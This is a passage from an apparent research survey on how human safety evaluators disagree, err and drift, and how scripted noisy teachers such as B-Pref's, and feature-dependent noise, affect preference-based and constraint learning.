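The two raters give the same label to 960 of 1,000 segments, so raw agreement is 96%. But each labels 97% of the segments safe, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.97^2+0.03^2=0.9418$. Kappa is therefore $(0.96-0.9418)/(1-0.9418)$, or 0.31. If each had labeled half the segments unsafe, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

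The lower figure is more useful for learning a constraint. At least one evaluator objected to 50 segments, and both objected to only 10 of those. If A is right about every segment, B missed 20 of the 30 unsafe segments and raised 20 false alarms, even though the two agreed 96% of the time. In RLSF, each of those misses would violate the condition that a segment labelled safe contains no unsafe steps.

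Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of evaluators, to data with missing labels and to rating scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole data set. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.04 and $D_e$ is about 0.058, so alpha is also 0.31. Betschinske and Peters follow the convention that a value above 0.80 counts as strong agreement and one between 0.67 and 0.80 as acceptable.

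The gap between raw and corrected agreement also appears in real data. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), evaluators who labelled tweets had a raw agreement above 97% for both scams and adult content, but the average kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. The study's explanation is that scams are rare and harder to label consistently. In Betschinske and Peters's study, the three engineers judged each braking event, then saw a computer's verdict and rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale. All three gave the same answer for 76% of the 204 events, more than on any other question, yet alpha was only 0.12. Nearly every answer was "strongly agree", so chance could account for most of the matches.

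To tell a careless evaluator from a careful one with unusual standards, researchers need to measure test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives an item the same label the second time. Kappa and alpha can't separate the two. Test-retest consistency also provides a baseline for disagreement between people. Suppose that two evaluators share a standard but each gives the wrong label to one clip in ten, at random. They will agree with each other, and with their own earlier labels, on $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%, of the clips. If they match themselves on 82% of clips but each other on only 65%, random errors can't explain the difference.

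### What a hundred evaluators disagree about

Most labelling projects use three to five evaluators per item, which is too few to show how opinion divides. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. In one part, 990 chatbot conversations each have 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. In the other, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The conversations are harder to judge than ordinary chats because their users were trying to provoke an unsafe answer.

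For the set of 350, evaluators answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the evaluator's overall label "unsafe", so someone who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions, independently each time, would label about 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 evaluators for poor work, just over 60% of the remaining labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

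The same 350 conversations also have "gold" labels from specialists who write the guidelines for such evaluations. One specialist gave each label and a group of five checked it. The majority label from ordinary evaluators differed from the gold label on 34% of conversations. The majority said "safe" and the specialists "unsafe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Judged against the specialists, the crowd missed harms about seven times as often as it raised false alarms. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since independent mistakes would largely cancel out among 104 people. Most of the gap must come from something many evaluators shared, such as a looser reading of the questions, a higher tolerance or unfamiliarity with some of the harms. An engineer who treated the majority label as the truth would never notice the problem, however many people took part.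 But the crowd wasn't necessarily wrong, because the specialists know the company's policy and ordinary users may reasonably object to different things.

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) obtained 40 ratings per question for each of the 990 conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes were close, with 15 to 25 on each side. If opinion on a conversation is evenly split, three evaluators chosen at random will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and five will be unanimous about 6% of the time. A data set with three labels per item will therefore contain many disputed items whose labels all agree.

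The evaluators in that experiment came from two countries and two labelling platforms. For each conversation, the researchers compared every pair of evaluators' answers to 24 safety questions. On average, two people in the United States disagreed on about one of the 24 questions, while two people in India disagreed on a little over two. Women agreed with one another more than men did. The paper's abstract also reports significant differences between platforms, but according to its results section these were not statistically significant. All these figures measure raw disagreement, so a group that answers "safe" to almost everything will look more consistent than one that raises more concerns, even if the first group pays less attention.

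Homan and colleagues pooled the data from these projects, which gave them 252 evaluators and 1,340 conversations, and tried to separate the influence of the person from that of the conversation. In simplified form, their model of one label is

$$Q_{ij}=\alpha+\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_kX_k+\epsilon.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ measures how strict person $i$ is in general, and $\gamma_j$ measures how unsafe conversation $j$ seems to people in general. The $X$ terms record the person's gender, ethnic group, age and education. Everything else falls under $\epsilon$, including slips, changes of mind and one person's reaction to one particular conversation. Because the model is Bayesian, each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

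A model that included only the evaluator and the conversation explained about 59% of the variation in labels. Adding demographic terms and the phase of data collection raised this to about 60%. Demographic groups may help explain why some evaluators are stricter than others, but the model already had a separate term for each evaluator's strictness. Knowing an evaluator's demographic group is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how that evaluator labels.

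Ethnic group had no clear effect on its own but mattered in combination with other characteristics, so comparing group averages could miss its effect. By the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White evaluators to do so. Evaluators were generally more likely to call a conversation unsafe when the specialists considered the harm more severe, but this effect was stronger for some groups. For Indigenous evaluators, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones, while for White evaluators it rose by 11 percentage points. The Indigenous group had only ten members, and some results for it are very imprecise. Indigenous evaluators with no more than a high-school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White evaluators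 to call content unsafe, but the plausible range ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference.

### When the same person judges twice

Four months after the first round of the two-country experiment, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated it, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues don't give the number of repeated answers, but it can't have exceeded 24,750 per person (25 questions about each of 990 conversations), so the least consistent evaluator changed at least 13% of their answers. The other eight contradicted themselves fewer than ten times, which may mean they were careful, although someone who always answers "safe" would also be consistent.

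Rewording a request can have a similar effect to a gap of four months. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

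Nobody could defend both of those ratings, but the general figure comes from just three pairs of requests, and the requests in each pair were similar, not identical. An evaluator who sees a real difference between ignoring an alarm and disabling a shutdown would count as somewhat inconsistent. In another data set, Ghafouri and colleagues found people who had scored the same chatbot answer more than once, including one who gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the examples show that people sometimes contradict themselves this way, but not how often.

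Evaluators with above-median inconsistency were also more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the rest. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were symmetrical noise, removing it should not shift the average this much. But part of the link may be an artefact of the scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to contradict themselves. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so an engineer can't screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire.

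Two retest studies outside safety help show which judgments are unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and chose again three days later. Choices first marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This fits the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that people are least reliable when two options are nearly equal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, though this is a fairly loose test. Agreement between people was still low, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, so a low alpha doesn't show that individuals are answering at random.

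### Clear questions and borderline cases

People agree much more when they have a specific rule to apply. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, evaluators decided whether a chatbot's answer committed one described violation. Pairs of evaluators gave the same verdict in 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. By contrast, Oesterling and colleagues point out that BeaverTails, a widely used collection of chatbot exchanges, has only "safe" and "unsafe" labels and no detailed guidelines. Evaluators who label such exchanges may also mistakenly judge the user's request instead of the answer, so a harmful request with a proper refusal could get either label.

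Better instructions can greatly reduce disagreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), evaluators looked for arguments with unstated premises. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.018 in the first round, barely above chance. It rose to 0.454 by the third, after the researchers required them to write out the premises and narrowed the range of topics. Much of the early disagreement apparently came from uncertainty about the task rather than the texts. An alpha of 0.454 is still low, so some disagreement remained.

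A clear rule helps less when the case is borderline. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, people received the relevant rule and decided whether an item broke it. Their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's labels for 88.1% of plain requests but only 72.6% of chatbot answers that the researchers had deliberately placed near the boundary of a rule. A language model wrote the labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but lower agreement near the boundary is unsurprising. This matters for learned constraints because a policy that maximises reward tends to operate close to its limit, where evaluators are least reliable.

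Evaluators given the same task and instructions may still use different thresholds for what counts as a violation. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two evaluators found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of items in the third round, while a newcomer found it in 66.7%. The newcomer's agreement with each of the others was barely above chance. Adding one evaluator can therefore greatly change the apparent number of violations, and the agreement figures don't show whether the newcomer misunderstood the task or was stricter.

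### Disagreement about driving

People agree almost perfectly about traffic when the question concerns a visible fact. For *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled images of driving scenes. The table shows their results beside the three engineers' verdicts on whether emergency braking was justified. Kappa and alpha are not strictly comparable, but both adjust for chance agreement.

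| Question | Evaluators | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a stop sign? | 2 | 0.93 (kappa) |
| How dense is the traffic? | 2 | 0.69 (kappa) |
| How good is the visibility at the intersection? | 2 | 0.33 (kappa) |
| Was the emergency braking justified? | 3 | 0.70 (alpha) |

Panels of two or three people give only rough figures, but the pattern is plausible because visibility has no obvious cut-off between good and poor, whereas a stop sign is either there or not.

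The engineers' labels varied most on near misses. A rule-based program had classified 168 of the 204 braking events as false alarms and the other 36 as justified. At least one engineer was neutral or disagreed with the program on only 15 of the 168, and in all 15 the car had passed close to a pedestrian, a cyclist or another road user. At least one was neutral or disagreed on 21 of the 36, and in 18 of those the driver could have avoided the collision with a tiny change in speed.

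Betschinske and Peters suggest that the replays contributed to the disagreement because they showed moving outlines from above rather than the driver's view. The engineers also used the rating scale differently. One chose a neutral or "somewhat" answer 32 times when rating whether the braking was justified, while the others did so 3 and 11 times. This may reflect cautious answering more than a different view of the traffic.

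People in a moving simulator consider things that a measure of distance or speed leaves out. In a study by van Elburg and colleagues, participants rated their comfort throughout each ride by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable). When the car drove in the livelier style, a crossing pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort, even though the car moved in exactly the same way until it stopped. With the calm style, the pedestrian made no significant difference. A cost function based on the car's motion alone would score the rides with and without a pedestrian equally, but the participants evidently considered what would happen if the car failed to stop.

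Most participants gave fairly similar ratings when they repeated a ride, but participants differed widely in when and how strongly they reacted. This suggests that some of the variation between them is stable. The researchers judged consistency from plots and dropped inconsistent responses before averaging, so the averages describe the steadier participants.

### Is a minority judgment an error or information?

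Some labels should clearly be discarded. Among the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed from the set of 350 conversations, some had worked suspiciously fast and others had given every conversation the same label. Their labels gave little information about the conversations, whatever their opinions were. The dispute is over whether to discard labels from people who did the work and reached an unusual conclusion.

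Researchers often treat unusual judgments as a sign of poor work. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), people watched short clips of traffic events and rated the risk after each one. The researchers removed sequences of ratings that were inconsistent with the rest of the group's, which left 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people. Homan and colleagues used an unusually high rate of disagreement as one warning sign, then inspected the suspicious evaluators' answers by hand and excluded 31 people in all. Such filters are reasonable because they can catch mistakes. If a car ahead brakes sharply and someone's risk ratings fall as the gap closes, that person has probably misread the scale.

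However, a person who notices a hazard that everyone else missed will also disagree with the group. When the three engineers looked for overlapping outlines, the best caught 97% and the worst only half, so a majority vote could easily have overruled someone who was right. Attentive people are most likely to be alone in noticing the hazards that are hardest to see, and a filter based on agreement could discard those labels.

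Aroyo and colleagues have a more basic objection, because they treat differences between evaluators as diversity and don't assume that researchers should remove them. Oesterling and colleagues similarly warn that majority voting can hide minority perspectives. In the conversation about the lynching tree, a large majority of the Black evaluators chose "unsafe", but at most half of the White evaluators did. Which view counts as the minority error therefore depends on whom the researchers hired, which has no bearing on whether the reply was acceptable.

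Ghafouri and colleagues object to both sides for arguing about how to combine people's preferences without first checking that the answers express any. If somebody answers at random, keeping the answer as a minority perspective treats noise as a value. They would therefore check whether each person answers consistently before checking whether people agree with each other. Consistency seems the better test, since it keeps consistent dissenters in the data and catches inconsistent evaluators who happen to side with the majority. But their own results show that it isn't neutral either, because it tends to remove lenient judgments.

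Researchers can apply a version of this test without asking anyone the same question twice. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated emotional situations on 17 scales. The researchers randomly split each person's situations into two halves and compared how that person's ratings differed from the average in each half. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the evaluators' identities. Most of the apparent noise therefore came from stable differences between people. The same calculation would work for safety labels if each evaluator has labelled enough items.

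An evaluator who consistently differs from others may still be wrong. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will misapply them in the same way every time and pass any test of consistency. In the study of political arguments, the researchers attributed one evaluator's labels to systematic error rather than real disagreement. They excluded that person but acknowledged that error is hard to separate from legitimate variation.

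Asking people for their reasons is expensive, and their explanations may be rationalisations. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer the reasons from the labels. Their program marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model that predicts one evaluator's labels from those concepts. The model treats a text as safe unless a concept in it counts against it. If the model shows that an evaluator objects whenever a weapon appears in the user's request, even when the chatbot refuses to help, the evaluator has probably been judging the request when they should have been judging the reply. In tests where language models served as the evaluators, the simple models predicted labels with more than 80% accuracy. These models can show what a person reacts to, but someone still has to judge whether that reaction is a mistake.

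If people still disagree after clearer instructions and a second look, they most likely have different standards, and there is no error to correct. Keeping the minority's labels preserves that information, but the agent needs one cost function and one threshold, so somebody still has to choose between the standards or find a compromise. A majority vote is a particularly blunt way to choose. If 30% of people consider an overtake dangerous, the vote gives it a cost of zero, and an agent that maximises reward will overtake like that whenever it saves time.

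## Which human errors do scripted evaluators imitate, and which do they leave out?

Scripts can imitate an evaluator who is careless, forgetful or struggles when a choice is close, because each fault takes only a line or two of code to write. So far, scripts leave out several errors that people make when they watch for danger, such as missing a hazard because hazards have become rare.

### The six teachers of B-Pref

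B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes six simulated evaluators, called teachers, that each compare two segments and pick the better one. The tasks involve walking robots and robot arms. The comparisons concern performance, not safety, but the formulas would also work for safety if the reward were replaced with the negative of the cost.

Let $r_t(A)$ be the true reward at step $t$ of segment $A$, let $H$ be the number of steps, and let $R(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}r_t(A)$ be the segment's total. The perfectly rational teacher, an oracle, picks the segment with the higher total. The stochastic teacher picks $A$ over $B$ with probability

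$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliable this teacher is. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the oracle. B-Pref uses $\beta=1$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The myopic teacher imitates a person who remembers the end of a segment best. It compares segments by their weighted totals, $\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r_t$ with $\gamma=0.9$, so the last step counts in full and each earlier step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. In the 50-step segments used for the walking robots, the last seven steps carry more than half of the weight.

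The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither total reaches a threshold, as a person might when both clips are hopeless. The indifferent teacher answers "equally good" if the totals differ by less than a threshold. Both thresholds equal a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment as long as the clips, so they rise as the agent improves. The randomly mistaken teacher gives the opposite of the oracle's answer with probability $\epsilon=0.1$.

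Suppose segment $A$ shows a robot that starts well and then stumbles, earning rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and segment $B$ shows one that starts badly and recovers, earning 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. If the current policy earns 3.0 on average over four steps, both thresholds are 0.3.

| Teacher | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 2.0 is more than 1.8 | $A$ |
| Stochastic | $1/(1+e^{-0.2})=0.55$ | $A$ with probability 55%, otherwise $B$ |
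| Myopic | 1.58 is less than 1.69 | $B$ |
| Skipping | The totals exceed 0.3, so it answers | $A$ |
| Indifferent | The difference of 0.2 is below 0.3 | Equally good |
| Randomly mistaken | Flips the oracle's answer one time in ten | $A$ with probability 90%, otherwise $B$ |

The stochastic teacher's reliability depends on the units of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, the teacher would pick $A$ 88% of the time, even though the robots would behave the same way. The same $\beta$ can therefore represent a careful person on one task and a careless one on another.

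Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with each teacher. Both did fairly well with the perfectly rational, skipping and indifferent teachers but often did badly with the stochastic and randomly mistaken ones. The stochastic teacher's random errors hurt performance even though the algorithms had essentially the right model of that teacher, since they fit their reward functions with the same formula that generates its answers.

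### What the teachers take for granted

Every scripted teacher starts from the exact reward at each step and then adds its error, which people can't do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this point about Boltzmann rationality, the general name for models like the stochastic teacher's. To err with exactly those probabilities, a person would have to know the reward perfectly. An evaluator who hasn't noticed a cyclist is judging from incomplete information, which is different from adding noise to the correct reward.

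The teachers also share one true reward, whereas real evaluators may have different standards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling real evaluators' comparisons produces a single score that depends on how the researchers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model, rather than a neutral "human preference".

Some sets of preferences can't be represented by giving each option a single score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four possible chatbot answers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Evaluators' preferences form a circle: they prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. When $a$ or $b$ is compared with $c$ or $d$, evaluators on average prefer $a$ or $b$, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rate $c$ and $d$ higher. None of B-Pref's teachers could produce such a circle,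 because each reduces a segment to one number.

The two teachers that answer at random make each error independently of the others. If the randomly mistaken teacher judged the same pair three times, a majority vote would cut its error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The myopic teacher repeats the same wrong answer whenever it judges the same pair, but its fault is still simple and applies equally to every pair.

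Finally, the scripted teachers judge only what happens inside the segment. People also consider what is likely to happen next, as the participants in van Elburg's driving simulator did when a pedestrian crossed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of choosing between two cars partly by how well each will age. The paper shows that a standard learning method can produce a badly wrong reward function because it can't tell whether people like a state for itself or for what it leads to.

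### Errors that depend on the segments

People are more likely to mislabel some pairs of segments than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces B-Pref's constant error rate with a function $N(A,B)$, the probability that the evaluator mislabels the pair $A$ and $B$. The noise is uniform if $N$ is constant, and the paper calls it feature-dependent if $N$ depends on what the segments contain.

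Similarity noise makes the teacher more likely to err when two segments look alike. One version sets the error probability to $N=\min(1,\,1/D^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two segments' states and actions. The teacher errs 1% of the time at a distance of 10, and 25% of the time at a distance of 2. Another version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed each segment into a short list of numbers.

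Magnitude noise depends on how much the segments differ in a physical quantity. For the walking robots this is joint torque, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and are hard to judge. Margin noise flips the labels of the pairs to which the agent's current reward model gives the closest scores. At a noise rate of 20%, it flips the closest 20% of pairs. Hybrid noise combines the margin with similarity or magnitude.

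Li and colleagues tried these scripts on RIME, a method designed and tested for uniform noise. RIME detects wrong labels by comparing them with the learned reward model's predictions. The experiments covered three simulated walking or running robots and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs per setting. The table shows how often a feature-dependent script led to a lower average return than uniform noise at the same rate. It includes an "adversarial" script that uses the true labels to choose errors RIME is unlikely to catch.

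| Share of wrong labels | Walking and running: worse than uniform | Robot arm: worse than uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 15 |
| 20% | 11 of 24 | 10 of 15 |
| 30% | 18 of 24 | 13 of 15 |
| 40% | 16 of 24 | 11 of 15 |

(For the robot arm at 20%, the paper's summary gives 8 of 15, but its reported returns give 10.)

The type of noise sometimes made a large difference. On HalfCheetah with 30% wrong labels, the average return was 473 with uniform noise and 182 with margin noise. With 40% wrong labels, a hybrid of margin and similarity noise reduced it from 309 to almost zero. But on Walker with 40% wrong labels, the return was 360 with similarity noise alone and 120 with uniform noise. Confusing two similar segments may do little harm, because their true rewards are usually similar.

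The counts are less reliable than they look because results varied widely between runs. On Quadruped with 10% wrong labels, for example, returns averaged 575 (standard deviation 270) with uniform noise and 443 (standard deviation 134) with similarity noise. Li and colleagues also tested three methods that have no mechanism for detecting wrong labels. By their count, RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. So success against uniform noise is weak evidence that a method can handle structured errors.

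On pairs that are hard to tell apart, these scripts make more errors than a confused person would. Someone who can't tell two segments apart will guess and be right half the time. The margin script gives the wrong answer to every pair below its cutoff, and the similarity formula does the same at any distance of 1 or less. An evaluator would have to know the right answer to be wrong that reliably. The margin script also depends on the learned reward model, which a human evaluator never sees, so it works better as a stress test than as a model of human error.

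Li and colleagues also used image-processing language models as teachers, and these models' mistakes do follow a recognisably human pattern. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the smallest model gave the wrong answer for 45.8% of pairs, mostly when the two images looked alike. The agent still learned fairly well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when a script made the same share of errors at random. The error rate alone could not have predicted that difference. In a harder football task, one model failed to notice that the ball was already in the goal, an error closer to missing a hazard.

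### What happens when the model of the evaluator is wrong

A learning method always relies on an assumption about how people choose, and researchers have studied what happens when that assumption is false. Most of this work uses demonstrations rather than safety labels. In these studies, a program infers the reward a person was pursuing from the person's actions.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as myopia, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A program that treated such a person's errors as random could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial estimate. In one example, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The program assumes that the person considered both, and infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much.

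The program could avoid this with an imperfect model. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming plain noise. With the right model, a biased person's behavior could even reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. In a simulated merging task, far-sighted drivers behaved much the same whatever their preferences, while short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

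Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward. They prove a worst-case result for continuous actions: for any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, and they consider it unlikely in practice that a person would differ from the model in this way.

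Their second result is more hopeful. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behaviour. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

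$D_{KL}$ measures how much the real behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour in a state, and the right-hand side averages this over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from the condition and is larger when behaviour reveals the reward parameters more sharply. Halving the average error in the model of the person also halves the bound on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. As the assumed model of the human moved closer to this program, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is good evidence that the theory can hold for real human errors,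 but the experiment used a program in place of the people, and its only unknown was the position of the pad.

The hopeful result would be hard to apply to safety labels. Its condition has to hold in every state, so every answer must carry some information about every parameter. A label for an empty road carries none about how dangerous it is to pass close to a cyclist. If that danger is one of the parameters, the condition fails and the bound no longer applies. An evaluator who regularly overlooks cyclists also makes a different kind of error from the one the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and Chan and colleagues found the worst results when the actual and assumed errors differed in kind.

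### Errors that the scripts omit

People miss more hazards when hazards are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of images contain one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same effect in searches of baggage X-rays. When targets are rare, people inspect fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there, so they raise fewer false alarms but find fewer targets.

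The low prevalence effect also occurs in driving. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined danger ratings from 48 drivers with data on which hazards other drivers missed in road videos, and found that even the most dangerous hazards were subject to the effect. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, researchers have found similar effects in a driving simulator, and the effects tend to grow as hazards become rarer.

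When hazards are rare, random label flips produce mostly false alarms, while a person's errors are probably mostly misses. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 segments are unsafe. A script that flips 10% of labels, as in one of the tests by Low and colleagues, would produce on average 3 misses and 97 false alarms. A person who misses 40% of rare hazards would miss 12 and probably raise few false alarms. The difference should grow during training, because a human evaluator sees fewer hazards as the policy gets safer and will probably miss a larger share of them, while the script's error rate stays at 10%.

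Some hazards are also hard to see, even when they are common. All three engineers in Betschinske and Peters's study missed the same overlap between two road users. Simulated evaluators with independent errors would seldom all miss the same hazard, and none of the teachers in B-Pref has a setting for how visible a hazard is. Similarity noise comes closest, but two segments that look alike can differ in a small detail that makes one of them dangerous.

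Scripted evaluators also leave out fatigue. B-Pref's simulated teachers are as accurate on the last pair as on the first, whereas the human overseer in the Atari experiment had to stay alert for 4.5 hours. No published study appears to measure how error rates change over a long session of labelling an agent's behaviour for safety, so anyone simulating fatigue would have to guess those rates.

An evaluator's standard can drift without any loss of attention. According to the X-ray research, part of the effect of rarity comes from such a shift, as people become less willing to report a target. Fear can have the opposite effect. In the experiment reported in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, participants saw a mix of televisions and telephones and judged which kind of factory they were in. If the television factory was the undesirable one, participants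 under threat needed to see a smaller share of televisions to conclude that they were in it. Perhaps an evaluator who has just watched a bad crash would likewise call the next close pass unsafe on weaker evidence, but the experiment didn't involve safety labels. The four-month retest by Aroyo and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because a count of contradictions doesn't show whether anyone had become stricter.

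A visible crash may also change how people judge what came before it. An evaluator may call an overtake with a narrow gap reckless if the car then crashes, but accept the same overtake if it doesn't. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, some about accident investigations. In *Investigators are human too*, participants who judged patient-safety incidents held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse. They did not rate incidents with worse outcomes as more avoidable, but they rated nearly all incidents as fairly avoidable, with averages of about 4 out of 5.

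In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the outcome, the reverse of the usual finding. However, they still remembered their expectations as closer to what had happened. It is therefore uncertain how a crash would change people's labels for the seconds before it, and none of these studies asked people to label an agent's behaviour. The myopic teacher would give extra weight to a crash at the end of a segment, but it would not reassess the earlier steps in light of it.

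The scripts in B-Pref and in the work of Li and colleagues also can't represent evaluators who set different thresholds between safe and unsafe. These scripts only compare segments, which requires no such threshold. The simulated evaluators of Liu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues do apply a threshold, but they all apply the same one, whereas the study of mental-health stigma showed that real evaluators' thresholds differ.

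Most of these errors would be easy to program. A script could miss hazards more often the rarer they are, or give each simulated evaluator its own tolerance for cost. Choosing realistic values is harder, because they have to come from studies of people.

### Why researchers still need scripts with errors

With a script, an experimenter can change one fault while everything else stays the same. Lee and colleagues altered the oracle in one way at a time so that any drop in performance had a single known cause. Experimenters can't do this with people because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they can't choose a person's biases, and people have several at once, including some that psychologists may not have discovered.

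Scripts are also the only practical way to test many error rates. For the walking and running robots alone, Li and colleagues tested RIME with nine kinds of noise at four rates on three tasks, five times each, for a total of 540 training runs. If each run used only 1,000 comparisons, or 4,000 for Quadruped, people would have to label about 1.1 million comparisons, which would take 3,000 hours at ten seconds each. They also could not make errors at a chosen rate, such as 20% in one run and 30% in the next.

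Such a sweep can show, before anyone pays a human evaluator, that a method tolerates random errors but fails when errors cluster on close calls. It can't show which of those errors people make or how often, which Li and colleagues leave to future studies with non-expert users.

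## What do wrong labels do to a learned constraint?

When unsafe behaviour is rare, even a careful evaluator's "unsafe" labels can be mostly wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 driving segments are unsafe, and an evaluator correctly labels 95% of them "unsafe" but also gives that label to 5% of the 9,900 safe segments. The evaluator then produces 95 correct "unsafe" labels and 495 wrong ones, so only 95 of 590, or about 16%, are correct.

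The "safe" labels are far more reliable, since only 5 of 9,410 are wrong. As training makes the policy safer, a larger share of the "unsafe" labels is wrong, even if the evaluator is as accurate as before. Once only 10 of 10,000 segments are unsafe, fewer than 2% of the "unsafe" labels are right.

People who watch for rare hazards probably miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms than in the example above. Suppose an evaluator catches only 60 of the 100 unsafe segments but raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the safe ones. About 55% of the "unsafe" labels are now right, up from 16%, but 40 unsafe segments are labeled safe, compared with 5 before.

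A learning method pools the labels of similar states, so some labeling errors cancel out. The remaining damage depends on which errors evaluators make and on how the method turns the pooled labels into a cost.

### What a network learns from wrong labels

Let $c$ be the probability that a step is truly unsafe. This is 0 or 1 if the recorded state contains everything relevant. It can lie in between if, for example, the car's sensors can't show whether a pedestrian has seen the car. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. An "unsafe" label comes either from an unsafe step that the evaluator caught or from a safe step that set off a false alarm, so its probability is

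$$\tilde c=(1-m)\,c+f\,(1-c)=f+(1-m-f)\,c.$$

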